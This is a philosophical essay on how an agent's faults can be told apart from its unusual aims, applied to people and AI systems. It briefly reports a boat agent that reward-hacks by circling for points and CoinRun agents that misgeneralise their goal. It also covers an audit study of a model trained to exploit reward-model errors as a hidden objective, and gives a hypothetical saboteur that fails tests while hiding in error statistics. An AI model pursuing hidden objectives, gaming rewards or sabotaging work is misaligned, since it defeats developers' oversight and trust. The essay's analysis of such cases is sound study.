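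Tebben and Waterman (2014), in *Epistemic Free Riders and Reasons to Trust Testimony*, object that the practice is vulnerable to free riders, such as someone who relies on other people's careful reports without taking the same care herself. The same objection could be made to most useful social practices, including paying taxes, and some of them survive. But free riding does mean that a community needs to notice who is cheating, so trust takes more effort than Dogramaci suggests.

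Dogramaci says that his account would not apply to creatures whom evaluations cannot influence, and software does not mind disapproval. However, he observes that people often criticise someone absent in order to influence whoever is listening. An engineer who calls a model's reasoning irrational may be trying to persuade her colleagues to retrain it or stop relying on its answers.

Some models may be in Norman's position. Suppose a model detects a disease from scans very accurately, but by a method no doctor can follow. Doctors who have checked its record can sensibly rely on it, but they could not have reached its conclusions themselves, and they must check it again when it is used on a new kind of patient. On Dogramaci's account, their reluctance to call the model rational does not mean that it is inaccurate.

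### Actions that nobody can interpret

Joshua Gert compares irrationality to colour. In a review of Gert's 2012 book *Normative Bedrock*, Schueler explains that people learn the word "yellow" when others show them lemons and other yellow things. The word is useful because human eyes respond to lemons in much the same way, and people attribute exceptions to colour-blindness or odd lighting. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. Responses to painful things vary more, so people regard pain as something inside them rather than a feature of whatever hurt them.

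Gert thinks "irrational" depends on a different response. People automatically interpret one another's behaviour by looking for goals that would make sense of it. Occasionally this fails because they cannot find any goal that would justify the action's drawbacks. They then call the action irrational, and children learn the word from such cases. Gert does not think a deeper account of irrationality is possible or necessary. But he regards "that was irrational" as true or false, much like "that is yellow", so his is the only one of the four versions that treats irrationality as a property the word refers to. He uses human responses to explain how people came to have a word for that property.

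Schueler objects that whether someone has a goal is a fact about that person and does not depend on the observer. If an observer finds no goal, she may have missed it. If she finds one and thinks it isn't worth the cost, her interpretation has succeeded, and she is judging the goal by a standard. Gert's view requires people to call an action irrational before they assign it a goal, and Schueler doubts that they reach the judgement this way. The doubt seems justified, because it is hard to see how someone could tell that no goal would justify the cost without some idea of which goals are worth which costs.

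The account works better for some artificial agents than for others. A person who sees the boat agent going round in circles while on fire may not be able to imagine why it does this. Once she learns that the targets earn points, she can interpret the circling easily, so on this account it is not irrational, even though OpenAI's boat still does not race. The purchasing agent is easy to interpret from the start because it is obviously trying to make a profit, but people disagree about whether the possible profit justifies the risk. When responses vary this much, we cannot use the comparison with colour to decide whether the agent is irrational.

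People developed their habits of interpretation by dealing with other people and animals, so those habits may mislead them about a machine that is working well. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played a strong move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator at first took for a mistake. The commentator understood the program's goal but could not see how the move would help achieve it.

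### Strange beliefs in other societies

Anthropologists faced a similar problem in interpreting people. In the 1920s E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied the Azande of central Africa, who believed that some people were witches and that a man inherited witchcraft from his father. Since the men of a clan were all related through their fathers, it seemed to follow that if one was a witch, they all were. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande understood this argument but did not accept its conclusion.

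Peter Winch argued in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) that the Azande were not reasoning badly when they left a contradiction in their beliefs about witchcraft unresolved. In his view, they used the idea of witchcraft to cope with misfortune and with resentment among neighbours, not as a scientific theory whose consequences they had to work out. A European who insisted on the contradiction had misunderstood what the idea was for. Winch concluded that outsiders must first learn what counts as making sense in a society, and cannot assume that their own society's standards apply.

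Steven Lukes replied in *Some Problems about Rationality* (1967) that some standards must apply everywhere. If people in a society never distinguished affirming something from denying it, a visitor could not work out what they believed, or even that they had beliefs. So the visitor can discover that they reason strangely about witches only because they reason much as he does about rain and cattle. Lukes accepted that other standards vary from place to place, and that whether a belief is rational sometimes depends on which kind of standard is applied.

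The two positions are compatible on most points, and Lukes seems right about the minimum, but it rules out only extreme cases. It does not determine whether the Azande should have followed their argument to its conclusion, just as the law of non-contradiction does not determine whether the company should risk £10,000.

Browning and Theunissen draw on this debate for their pragmatic approach to language models. Lukes's argument is easy to apply to these models. If a model affirmed and denied every claim at random, it would have no beliefs to contradict, so a contradiction can be irrational only if most of the model's other answers are consistent with one another.

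Winch's advice is harder to apply to a language model. The Azande corrected one another, and a visitor could learn their standards by watching them do it. A model that invents a court case does not usually belong to a society of models that would judge it. Its training text came from people with many different standards, and its developers then added their own. An interpreter can ask what inventing the case achieves in the model's own terms, but she may find only that the text resembles other citations. If so, it may be better to explain the behaviour by how the model works, without calling it rational or irrational.

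### Human reasoning as the benchmark

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that AI researchers already take their standard of rationality from human beings. When researchers call a machine rational, they are making a normative claim, because they compare it with a benchmark it is supposed to meet. But Besold and Uckelman think this benchmark is how people actually reason, which may not be how they ought to reason.

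They give several reasons. Humans are the only commonly acknowledged examples of rationality, so researchers who want to build rational machines tend to copy them. People also need to understand a machine to work with it, and unpredictable behaviour frightens them. Besold and Uckelman also cite the "uncanny valley", the idea that a robot becomes disturbing when it is almost but not quite like a person. People often reason badly, so a machine that reasoned perfectly would differ from them and might seem eerie.

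A machine that reasoned as people do would make the same mistakes that people make in the psychologist Peter Wason's card task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people don't choose the 7, and many choose the 4.

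This seems a poor standard for most purposes. A company would be glad if its purchasing agent chose the right cards, and would probably not find it eerie. Besold and Uckelman exclude pocket calculators and projects that aim at mathematically ideal agents from their thesis, and they note that the evidence for the uncanny valley is inconsistent. Their thesis is more plausible for machines that people have to talk to and work beside, which need to be easy to understand. Even there, researchers adopt the standard because they want machines that people can get along with, and facts about human reasoning do not make it the right one.

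### How people use the words

In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) studied what people mean by "rational" and "reasonable". In one study they collected the 100 nouns that most often followed each adjective in more than 5 billion words of online news. They classified 33 per cent of the nouns after "rational" as abstract or concerned with an individual, compared with 6 per cent of those after "reasonable". For nouns whose meaning depended on the circumstances or on other people, the figures were 4 per cent after "rational" and 40 per cent after "reasonable". They found similar differences in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian.

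Other experiments used economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player divides $10 between herself and a stranger, who has to accept whatever she offers. Participants expected a reasonable person to share more than a rational one. In another experiment, 1,116 people recalled a time when they had acted either rationally or reasonably, then played the game. Those who recalled acting reasonably gave away $4.28 on average, and those who recalled acting rationally gave $3.96. The difference was statistically reliable but only 32 cents, a much weaker effect on behaviour than one might expect from how differently people describe the two kinds of person.

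The result was more surprising for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. According to game theory textbooks, the rational choice in a single round is to betray. The 387 participants were almost evenly divided about what "rational" required, with 197 expecting a rational person to betray and 190 expecting a rational person to cooperate. When asked about a reasonable person, 303 expected cooperation, so people do distinguish between the two words.

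Participants also tended to prefer a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable agent to act for the other side. If the company's managers share this preference, they may want a purchasing agent that drives a hard bargain. They could correctly call its behaviour rational while the company's suppliers correctly call it unreasonable.

*The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to 2,130 people in English-speaking Western samples and 697 Mandarin speakers in China. Participants regarded both rational and reasonable judgement as deliberate, so the distinction is not just between thought and feeling. They preferred rational judgement for roles with well-defined tasks and reasonable judgement for roles that require interpretation. This fits the community view, since people choose a standard according to the job. But the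 results fit equally well with the view that "rational" and "reasonable" describe different properties.

People's judgements of machines are harder to study. Researchers often show participants pictures of a robot and ask them to choose between a description that mentions its mental states and one that does not. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) argues that these questionnaires leave out half of what researchers want to know, which is whether people consider the robot rational. A pedestrian may believe that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting her but still expect it to act irrationally and fail to stop. Conversely, someone can describe a thermostat as doing the best thing for its goal without thinking that it wants anything.

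Datteri's criticism would also apply to an experiment that asked whether a machine's action was a decision or an error. A participant who answered "decision" might mean only that the machine had some mental state, and might also think the decision was terrible. The researcher would need to ask separately what the machine was trying to do, whether the action suited that aim, and whether the aim was the right one. Developmental psychologists have a method that doesn't rely on words. György Gergely and colleagues showed one-year-olds a film of a circle jumping over a barrier to reach another circle. When they removed the barrier, the infants looked longer if the first circle still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests they expected it to take the efficient route. A similar film of a robot could test what people expect of it without asking them to call it rational.

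### Whether a whole community can be wrong

If "irrational" expresses a community's standard, it may seem that the community can't be wrong about what is irrational. Slave owners who thought that running away was a sign of disease would then have been right by their own standard, and a critic who called the owners irrational would have been misusing the word.

This is a serious objection for anyone who defines "irrational" as "contrary to what our community accepts". Under that definition, a poll could settle whether something is irrational, and the majority would always be right. But none of the four writers defends that definition, and their replies to the objection differ.

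Gibbard's reply is the most complete. What people accept is a fact about them, so his scheme places it with the facts in the rows of the table, not with the norms in the columns. A critic can accept norms that forbid staking a whole budget and apply them to a company where everyone approves of doing so. She can say without contradiction that staking the budget would be irrational even if she came to approve of it herself. She cannot prove this to someone who accepts different norms unless they share another norm she can argue from. Some philosophers regard that as a fatal weakness, but it is not clear that a critic who believes in facts about rationality has a better argument to offer the same opponents.

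The objection does not apply to Szasz either, because he never said that the community's verdicts were correct. But his theory offers little help to an engineer who wants to know whether an agent reasons badly. It mainly gives her a reason to be suspicious when an owner describes a disobedient machine as ill.

Dogramaci's view allows criticism of some rules that a whole community shares. If everybody in a town forecast the weather from tea leaves, they would follow the same rule and trust each other's forecasts, but the forecasts would often be wrong. Shared rules are useful because they help people form true beliefs, and this one doesn't. Dogramaci and Horowitz also hold that a judgement about whether a belief is rational is true or false depending on how the believer used the evidence.

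Dogramaci makes no such criticism of a community whose rules are strange but reliable. He imagines Rami, who infers Fermat's Last Theorem directly from a simple axiom, although mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it. A community that reasoned like Rami might form as many true beliefs as we do. *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning* (Dogramaci, 2013) moves from an account of what the word "rational" does to an account of rationality itself. His earlier paper describes people's preference for their own rules over such alternatives as an arbitrary convention. On this view, two communities could each call the other irrational without either making a mistake that the other could point out.

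Joshua Gert's account relies on the responses of normal human beings, so one society can be wrong about what is irrational, just as a village of colour-blind people would be wrong about which tomatoes were ripe. But he cannot easily explain how normal people everywhere could be wrong, because their responses determine what the word "irrational" applies to.

### What agreement is evidence of

Agreement alone does not show that people are only expressing a standard. Surveyors agree about a mountain's height because they have measured the same mountain. Similarly, nearly everyone thinks it irrational to drink bleach for no reason, and the obvious explanation is that bleach burns the throat. If people's verdicts follow facts about harm this closely, it is less plausible that they merely express what a group has decided to disapprove of.

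Joshua Gert can accept this, since he thinks that the word "irrational" reports a property. Gibbard can accept most of it. He can say that the facts explain why drinking bleach hurts and why people came to accept norms against it, while the word "irrational" expresses their acceptance of those norms. In 1990 he argued that there are no moral facts, because the usefulness of coordination explains why people make moral judgements and we do not need moral facts to explain them. By 2003 he doubted that anyone could clearly state the difference between believing in such facts and denying them.

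The best evidence on the other side is the case of Norman, because people who know that his beliefs are reliable still call them irrational. But they might be responding to the fact that Norman has no evidence that he is clairvoyant. Dogramaci mentions that responses to such stories vary with people's cultural background, which would be a problem for the view that everyone is detecting the same fact. The evidence for this variation is weak, however. It came from a survey published in 2001, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost reported in 2015 that he could not reproduce its results.

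Agreement is weaker evidence for artificial agents than in the bleach case. People who agree about what a machine is trying to do may all be relying on assumptions that work for human beings. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that observers need such assumptions to infer anyone's aims from behaviour. Observers might all take a good move for a mistake, as the AlphaGo commentator did. Checking whether the machine wins the game can correct that kind of error, because winning is supposed to be both the machine's goal and the standard its critics use.

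The purchasing agent's stake is different because people don't agree about it. Everyone in the finance department may call it reckless while everyone in the developer's office calls it sound, and each group may have applied its own standard consistently for years. Somebody has to decide which community counts before the community view can be used to judge the stake. The company's contract might name one of the two groups, or a court might ignore both and ask what the public would expect.

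## Whether the facts about an agent can separate a fault from an unusual aim

Two observers may watch the same behavior from the boat agent and disagree about whether it shows a fault or an unusual aim. One may say that the agent is trying to win the race and steering terribly, the other that it is trying to collect points and steering well. Defenders of the coherence view need facts about the agent to settle who is right, because an action can conflict only with aims that the agent has. If the facts can't settle it, the observers must be adding something of their own, as defenders of the community view suspect.

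### Any aim fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never show whether an agent has a fault or an unusual aim. They wrote about machines that try to infer what people want by watching them, but the proof also applies to agents that aren't human. In the proof, a planner turns the agent's reward function into its policy. The reward function represents what the agent aims at, with values between −1 and 1, and the planner contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases.

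A reading of the agent pairs a planner with a reward function. It fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces the agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so she can predict what the agent would do in any situation and would learn nothing by watching it longer.

They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. We can therefore say that the boat agent aims to finish the race, to sink the other boats or to stay out of the lagoon, as long as we also say that it plans badly in a way that would lead from that aim to what it did.

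Three odd readings fit every policy. Suppose the boat can turn left, turn right or go straight at some point in the lagoon, and it turns left. The table shows these three readings, followed by two that people might actually propose.

| Reading | What the boat agent aims at | How it plans |
|---|---|---|
| Aimless | Nothing. Every move earns 0. | It turns left whatever the rewards are. |
| Perfectly successful | The moves it makes. Turning left earns 1 and the other moves earn 0. | It takes the move with the highest immediate reward. |
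| Perfectly perverse | Avoiding the moves it makes. Turning left earns −1 and the other moves earn 0. | It takes the move with the lowest immediate reward. |
| Good at collecting points | Points | Well |
| Bad at racing | Finishing the course | Very badly |

The agent has made no mistakes on the second reading and only mistakes on the third. But all five readings predict the same movements, so we can't use the game log to rule any of them out.

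Some ambiguity about aims is harmless. If we doubled every reward, for example, the agent would still prefer the same things. Other ambiguity disappears when we watch a perfect planner in enough different environments. But if we don't know how well the agent plans, even an unlimited number of environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show the risk for someone who wants to serve the agent's aims. Whatever this helper does, there is some possible aim for which she falls short of the best outcome by at least half as much as anyone could.

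### Why simplicity does not help

The perverse reading is not complicated, so we cannot dismiss it by preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is a standard way of making "simple" precise.

Suppose the shortest program for the boat agent's policy is 10,000 characters long. Any reading that fits must be enough to produce the policy, since we get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. If the instruction to do this takes 50 characters, no reading that fits can be shorter than 9,950. The three odd readings consist of the policy and a few extra lines, so they might take 10,100 characters each. A sensible reading can therefore be at most 150 characters shorter than an odd one, which is too little to matter.

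Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for humans the sensible reading is much longer than the odd ones, because it would have to specify every human bias and its exact strength. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human planning would have to include both facts. The argument is plausible, but they offer it only as a conjecture. It is also less convincing for the boat agent, since "collects points well" may be about as short as any reading that produces the policy.

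Even then, simplicity would barely favor one reading of an agent over its opposite. If we reverse all the rewards in a reading that fits, and replace its planner with one that does the opposite of what the original would do with those rewards, the two reversals cancel out. The new reading therefore also fits, and it is only slightly longer. For example, an agent that seems to want points and plan well could also be read as wanting to avoid points and planning exactly backwards.

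The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. We could invent a language in which the character 0 stands for our favourite reading and every other reading takes millions of characters. That reading would then be the simplest, but only because we had built our preference into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward function, have short programs. Most ordinary programming languages meet this requirement, though nobody has a general account of what makes a language reasonable.

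### What people add when they agree

People routinely judge what others want and how well they are pursuing it, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. One example is that agents usually take whichever of two actions they consider better.

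That assumption alone would exclude two of the odd readings of the boat agent. A perverse agent would not usually take the better action, and an agent with no aims would have no reason to keep circling in the same direction. But it would not exclude the reading in which the agent is perfectly successful, because an agent that aims at exactly the moves it makes always takes the better action. To exclude that reading, we also need an assumption about which aims are plausible.

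This supports the community view by explaining how people can agree that an agent is irrational without inferring it from the agent's behaviour. But it doesn't establish the view, because a shared assumption can also be true. For example, people may assume that strangers dislike pain because human bodies are alike, and biologists can investigate whether they are. Some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative also don't express approval of anything. "This agent rarely does the opposite of what it wants" is a claim about how the agent works, even if its behaviour can't confirm it.

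They also cite evidence that people's assumptions vary. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people changed their minds about which gamble was rational after hearing an argument. If the assumptions came directly from human biology, we would expect less variation. But people can differ about hard cases while agreeing about easy ones, and nearly everyone would reject the perverse reading of a man who eats when he is hungry.

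### Illness or unusual preference

Psychiatrists and their critics have argued about the same problem in people. Szasz held that diagnoses of mental illness express disapproval, and Bryan Caplan gave the claim a form that seems testable. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) starts from economists' distinction between constraints and preferences. A paralysed man is constrained because he can't walk. A heavy drinker, according to Caplan, could stop, but prefers alcohol to his career and family. Caplan calls such preferences extreme because few people share them, but he thinks they are usually transitive, so they would pass a test of coherence.

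Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test" to tell the two apart: "Can we change a person's behavior purely by changing his incentives?" If a drinker stops when someone points a gun at him, he was able to stop all along. If he carries on, Caplan infers that he very probably can't stop. An Econlib summary of the dispute contrasts a diabetic, who can't correct her insulin level at gunpoint, with an overeater, who can put down the doughnut. Real incentives are milder, but Caplan cites evidence that heavy users buy fewer drugs when the price rises, and that many will stop for a moderate payment.

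The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has replied to Caplan several times on his blog. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, he compares Alice, who has depression and an attention disorder, with Bob, an executive who has flu. Both would like to work long hours, but this week both go home early, can't concentrate and lie in bed. Caplan calls Alice's behaviour a preference and Bob's a constraint, but Alexander objects that their behaviour doesn't distinguish the two cases. He also points out that some symptoms don't respond to incentives. Some patients with schizophrenia can't keep to a train of thought, even when he tells them that a coherent sentence would help them get out of hospital.

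In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan answered that the incentive test deals with Alice and Bob. Flu reduces both how much weight he can lift and how much he wants to lift, so it is partly a constraint. He accepted that some cases are unclear but thought there were few of them. In his view, whatever a person does, she either wanted to do it or had to.

Alexander's next reply, *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), applied Caplan's test to physical illness. At gunpoint, someone with shingles could stop scratching, and someone with a migraine could go to a noisy party. By Caplan's test, then, shingles is a preference for scratching and a migraine is a preference for dark rooms. Flu does reduce how much weight people can lift, but that isn't why they go to the doctor.

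Alexander distinguishes goals, which a person is glad to have, from urges, which she would rather be without. Suppose Alice has a goal of strength 100 to attend her child's wedding, but a migraine gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in her room. She stays, and is miserable about it. If someone threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death would add 9,999 in favor of going, and she would go. That wouldn't show that she could have gone without the threat, or that she was content to stay.

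Caplan's strict division between preferences and constraints also fits badly with abilities that fade gradually. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines that a demon controls the nerves in his legs with a dimmer switch. At 25 per cent he can just barely walk, in agony, if the demon threatens to kill him, but at 24 per cent he can't. Caplan would apparently have to say that not walking is a preference at 25 per cent and a constraint at 24, although hardly anything has changed.

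In *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences* (2022), Chandra Sripada questions Caplan's assumption that people always do what they most want. If they did, their actions would reveal their strongest desires, and Caplan would be right about the woman who washes her hands for the thirteenth time. Sripada thinks people also have a limited capacity to suppress thoughts and urges. The woman could resist any one urge to wash, but the urges may come hundreds of times a day for years, and resisting them is unpleasant and leaves her less able to plan or solve problems. So she eventually gives in, although she most wants to stop.

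These objections show that the incentive test doesn't separate illness from preference. The test shows whether a person can act differently under a threat, which is sometimes worth knowing. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows why it could never have settled the dispute. What a drinker does at gunpoint is part of his policy, and the theorem holds even when the observer knows the whole policy. Caplan attributes the policy to a planner that does whatever the drinker most wants within the limits of his abilities, while Sripada attributes it to a planner that sometimes fails to control urges. Sripada supports his reading with laboratory research on self-control, so the choice between the two planners may not be arbitrary. But his evidence includes facts about how the mind works as well as what people do when threatened.

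Despite the tone of their exchange, Caplan and Alexander also agree that values help determine what counts as a mental illness. Alexander thinks the same is true of cancer, and that we overlook this only because nobody wants the suffering and death it causes.

### Threatening a machine

The incentive test is harder to apply to an artificial agent, because it requires an incentive that matters to the agent. If the developers of the boat agent announced that finishing the course was now worth a million points, the agent would keep circling because it has no way to process the announcement. Its failure to respond to this strong incentive wouldn't show that it was unable to race. The developers could instead retrain it with the new reward, after which it might race very well. But retraining gives the agent a new policy, which is more like giving a drinker a different brain than threatening him.

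A purchasing agent that runs on a language model can read a warning. If the company warns the agent in its instructions that losing the budget would close the business, and the agent then stakes only £1,000, it was able to keep money back all along. The company can also rule out a payment module that adds a zero to every stake, since the module would not respond to the warning. If the agent stakes £10,000 again, the result is much less informative. The agent may be unable to hold back, it may not have believed the warning, or it may give no weight to the company's survival. The module may also be broken, though the company could check that by looking up the stake the agent selected.

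Sripada's point about accumulated burden suggests another limit. Software may not find restraint tiring, but it can have a small chance of failing each time. An agent that turns down a ruinous deal 99 times in 100 will probably pass a single test. If it meets 200 such deals and the failures are independent, it has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of turning them all down. A tester who saw it decline one deal under threat might wrongly conclude that whenever it later accepted one, it did so because it preferred to.

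### Looking inside

Engineers can examine an agent's program, which the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof can't do. Suppose two boat agents have the same policy, and so move identically, but one looks up each move in a long table while the other estimates how many points each move will bring and picks the highest. Anyone who reads the code can tell them apart. It would be unreasonable to call the second agent aimless, because its estimate of points controls its steering.

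This is a good reply, because the theorem is only about behaviour. But most trained agents are neural networks, which contain millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Engineers trying to work out what such an agent aims at often start from the reward they used to train it, which can mislead them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the agents earned a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to head for the end, although nobody had rewarded them for that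 alone. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Even in this example, the agents may have aimed at the coin and wrongly learned that it is always on the right. Similarly, a man who goes to the old address of his favourite restaurant still wants to eat there but is mistaken about where it is. For a simple network, there may be no difference between a wrong goal and a wrong belief about the coin unless the network has separate parts for goals and beliefs. Researchers have to examine the network's internal workings to find out whether it does.

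In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a language model's aim. They trained the model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. This included things that reward models favour by mistake. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three discovered it. Their methods included searching the training data, questioning the model in unusual ways and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into components that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed.

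The result suggests that access to more than behaviour helps, though four teams are too few to show how much. The researchers could also check the teams' answers because they had put the aim there themselves. They couldn't do that for an aim that developed by accident. Investigators would have to decide what makes a component part of an aim. They might require that altering the component changes the agent's actions, and that the same component guides the agent in many situations. These requirements are sensible, and adopting them doesn't involve approving or disapproving of the agent. With them, facts about an artificial agent could rule out many interpretations that its behaviour leaves open.

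Knowing the agent's aim would not show whether the agent is faulty. If an examination proved that the boat agent chooses its actions by the expected number of points, the observer who thought it was trying to win would be mistaken about its aim, but she could still say that it has the wrong aim.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach sets aside what an agent aims at and asks whether its mistakes have a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into two parts:

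Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's error-incoherence:

Error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

The total covers all the questions in a set. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance as the kind of failure that causes industrial accidents.

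For example, suppose a purchasing agent should order 10 boxes of paper, but in four runs it orders 14, 16, 14 and 16. The average order is 15, so the squared bias is 5² = 25. Each order is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. The error is 25 + 1 = 26, and the error-incoherence is 1/26, or about 4 per cent, which is low because the agent is wrong in nearly the same way each time.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. They usually ran each model at least 30 times per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step.

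On all of these tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer partly because some questions are harder, so the most convincing evidence comes from the science questions and the software repairs, where Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often.

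Model size had a less uniform effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In the mathematical task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average repeated attempts this way, because it can't undo the extra actions, such as purchases.

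Error-incoherence can rise even as behaviour becomes less erratic. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1 in a larger model, its results vary less, but its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent because variance makes up a larger share of the error. Hägele and colleagues are clear that the measure is a proportion, but "more incoherent" is easily misread as "more erratic".

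It is also doubtful that bias corresponds to wrong goals and variance to accidents. A payment module that adds a zero to every stake makes a consistent error without pursuing any goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry may just have learned something false. An agent can also pursue a wrong goal in varied ways. In the software task, Hägele and colleagues record which tests a model's code passes and compare the record with a perfect one. A saboteur might always make its code fail exactly one of ten tests, chosen at random. Its average record is 0.9 on every test, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01. Its total error is 0.1, because it fails a tenth of the tests. The remaining 0.09 is variance, so the saboteur has an error-incoherence of 90 per cent even though it achieves its aim every time.

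The measure also depends on the target. If the purchasing agent should have ordered 15 boxes instead of 10, the same four orders have no bias, and their error-incoherence is 100 per cent rather than 4. Hägele and colleagues say that bias is defined only relative to a target, and they chose tasks with clear targets, such as the right answer to a question. They divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate where developers specify the objective badly. The boat agent's objective was badly specified, and by the developers' standard its circling is almost entirely bias.

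Variance can be measured without knowing the target. We can see that four orders differ without knowing how many boxes the company needed. Hägele and colleagues therefore reported only how much the answers varied for open-ended safety questions, which had no correct answer. Sonnet 4 answered one question, about being disconnected, differently on nearly every attempt. But to measure how different two answers were, the researchers had to convert each one into a list of numbers with a text-embedding program and calculate the distance between the lists. Two refusals in different words may be far apart by that measure, even though someone who cares only whether the model refused would count them as the same answer.

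## When a large risk is a mistake and when it is a choice

The finance director and the developer can agree that the purchasing agent aims to make money for the company, and that the deal had a 0.4 probability of returning £30,000, and still disagree about the £10,000 stake. How much risk to take also depends on the agent's risk attitude, which is how much weight it gives to bad or unlikely outcomes relative to the average value of all the outcomes.

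### Three rules for the same deal

An agent that maximises expected money takes the deal, because £12,000 on average is more than the £10,000 it would otherwise keep.

An agent may instead value each extra pound less the more it already has. Suppose the utility of a sum is its square root. Keeping the budget has a utility of √10,000 = 100, while the deal has an expected utility of 0.4 × √30,000 + 0.6 × √0 = 69.3, so this agent declines. It would prefer any certain sum above £4,800 to the deal, since √4,800 = 69.3. Like the agent that took the deal, it maximises expected utility and satisfies all the axioms of coherence.

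A third agent expects to meet the same deal again and again, and wants its money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If it stakes a fraction f of what it has, a win multiplies its holding by 1 + 2f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The growth rate is

0.4 × ln(1 + 2f) + 0.6 × ln(1 − f),

which is highest when 0.8/(1 + 2f) = 0.6/(1 − f), that is, when f = 0.1. The agent therefore stakes £1,000, and has £12,000 after a win or £9,000 after a loss. Investors call this rule the Kelly criterion.

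The rules differ most when the deal is repeated. An agent that stakes everything five times has an expected holding of £10,000 × 1.2⁵, or about £24,900. But its chance of winning all five rounds and ending with £2.43 million is only 0.4⁵, about 1 per cent. If it loses any round, it ends with nothing.

An agent that needs its budget to keep operating has a further reason for caution. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) contrasts two kinds of agent. Both can calculate perfectly, but one always chooses the option with the highest expected reward, while the other chooses the option that gives it the best chance of surviving the remaining rounds.

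### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The square-root agent declines the deal only because extra money is worth less to it the more it has. Some people seem to dislike risk itself. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two tosses of a fair coin, with payoffs already measured in utility. In the first, the agent wins 10 or loses 1. In the second, it wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, but hardly anyone would be.

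The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known conflict between expected utility and what people choose in 1953. His bets are easiest to compare if we imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Bet | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | Nothing | $5 million |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
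| D | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

Most people prefer A to B but prefer D to C. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money can explain both preferences. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they give no reason to prefer either bet in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. People who choose A and D seem to care that A makes them certain of $1 million, which is a feature of the whole bet and not of any one ticket.

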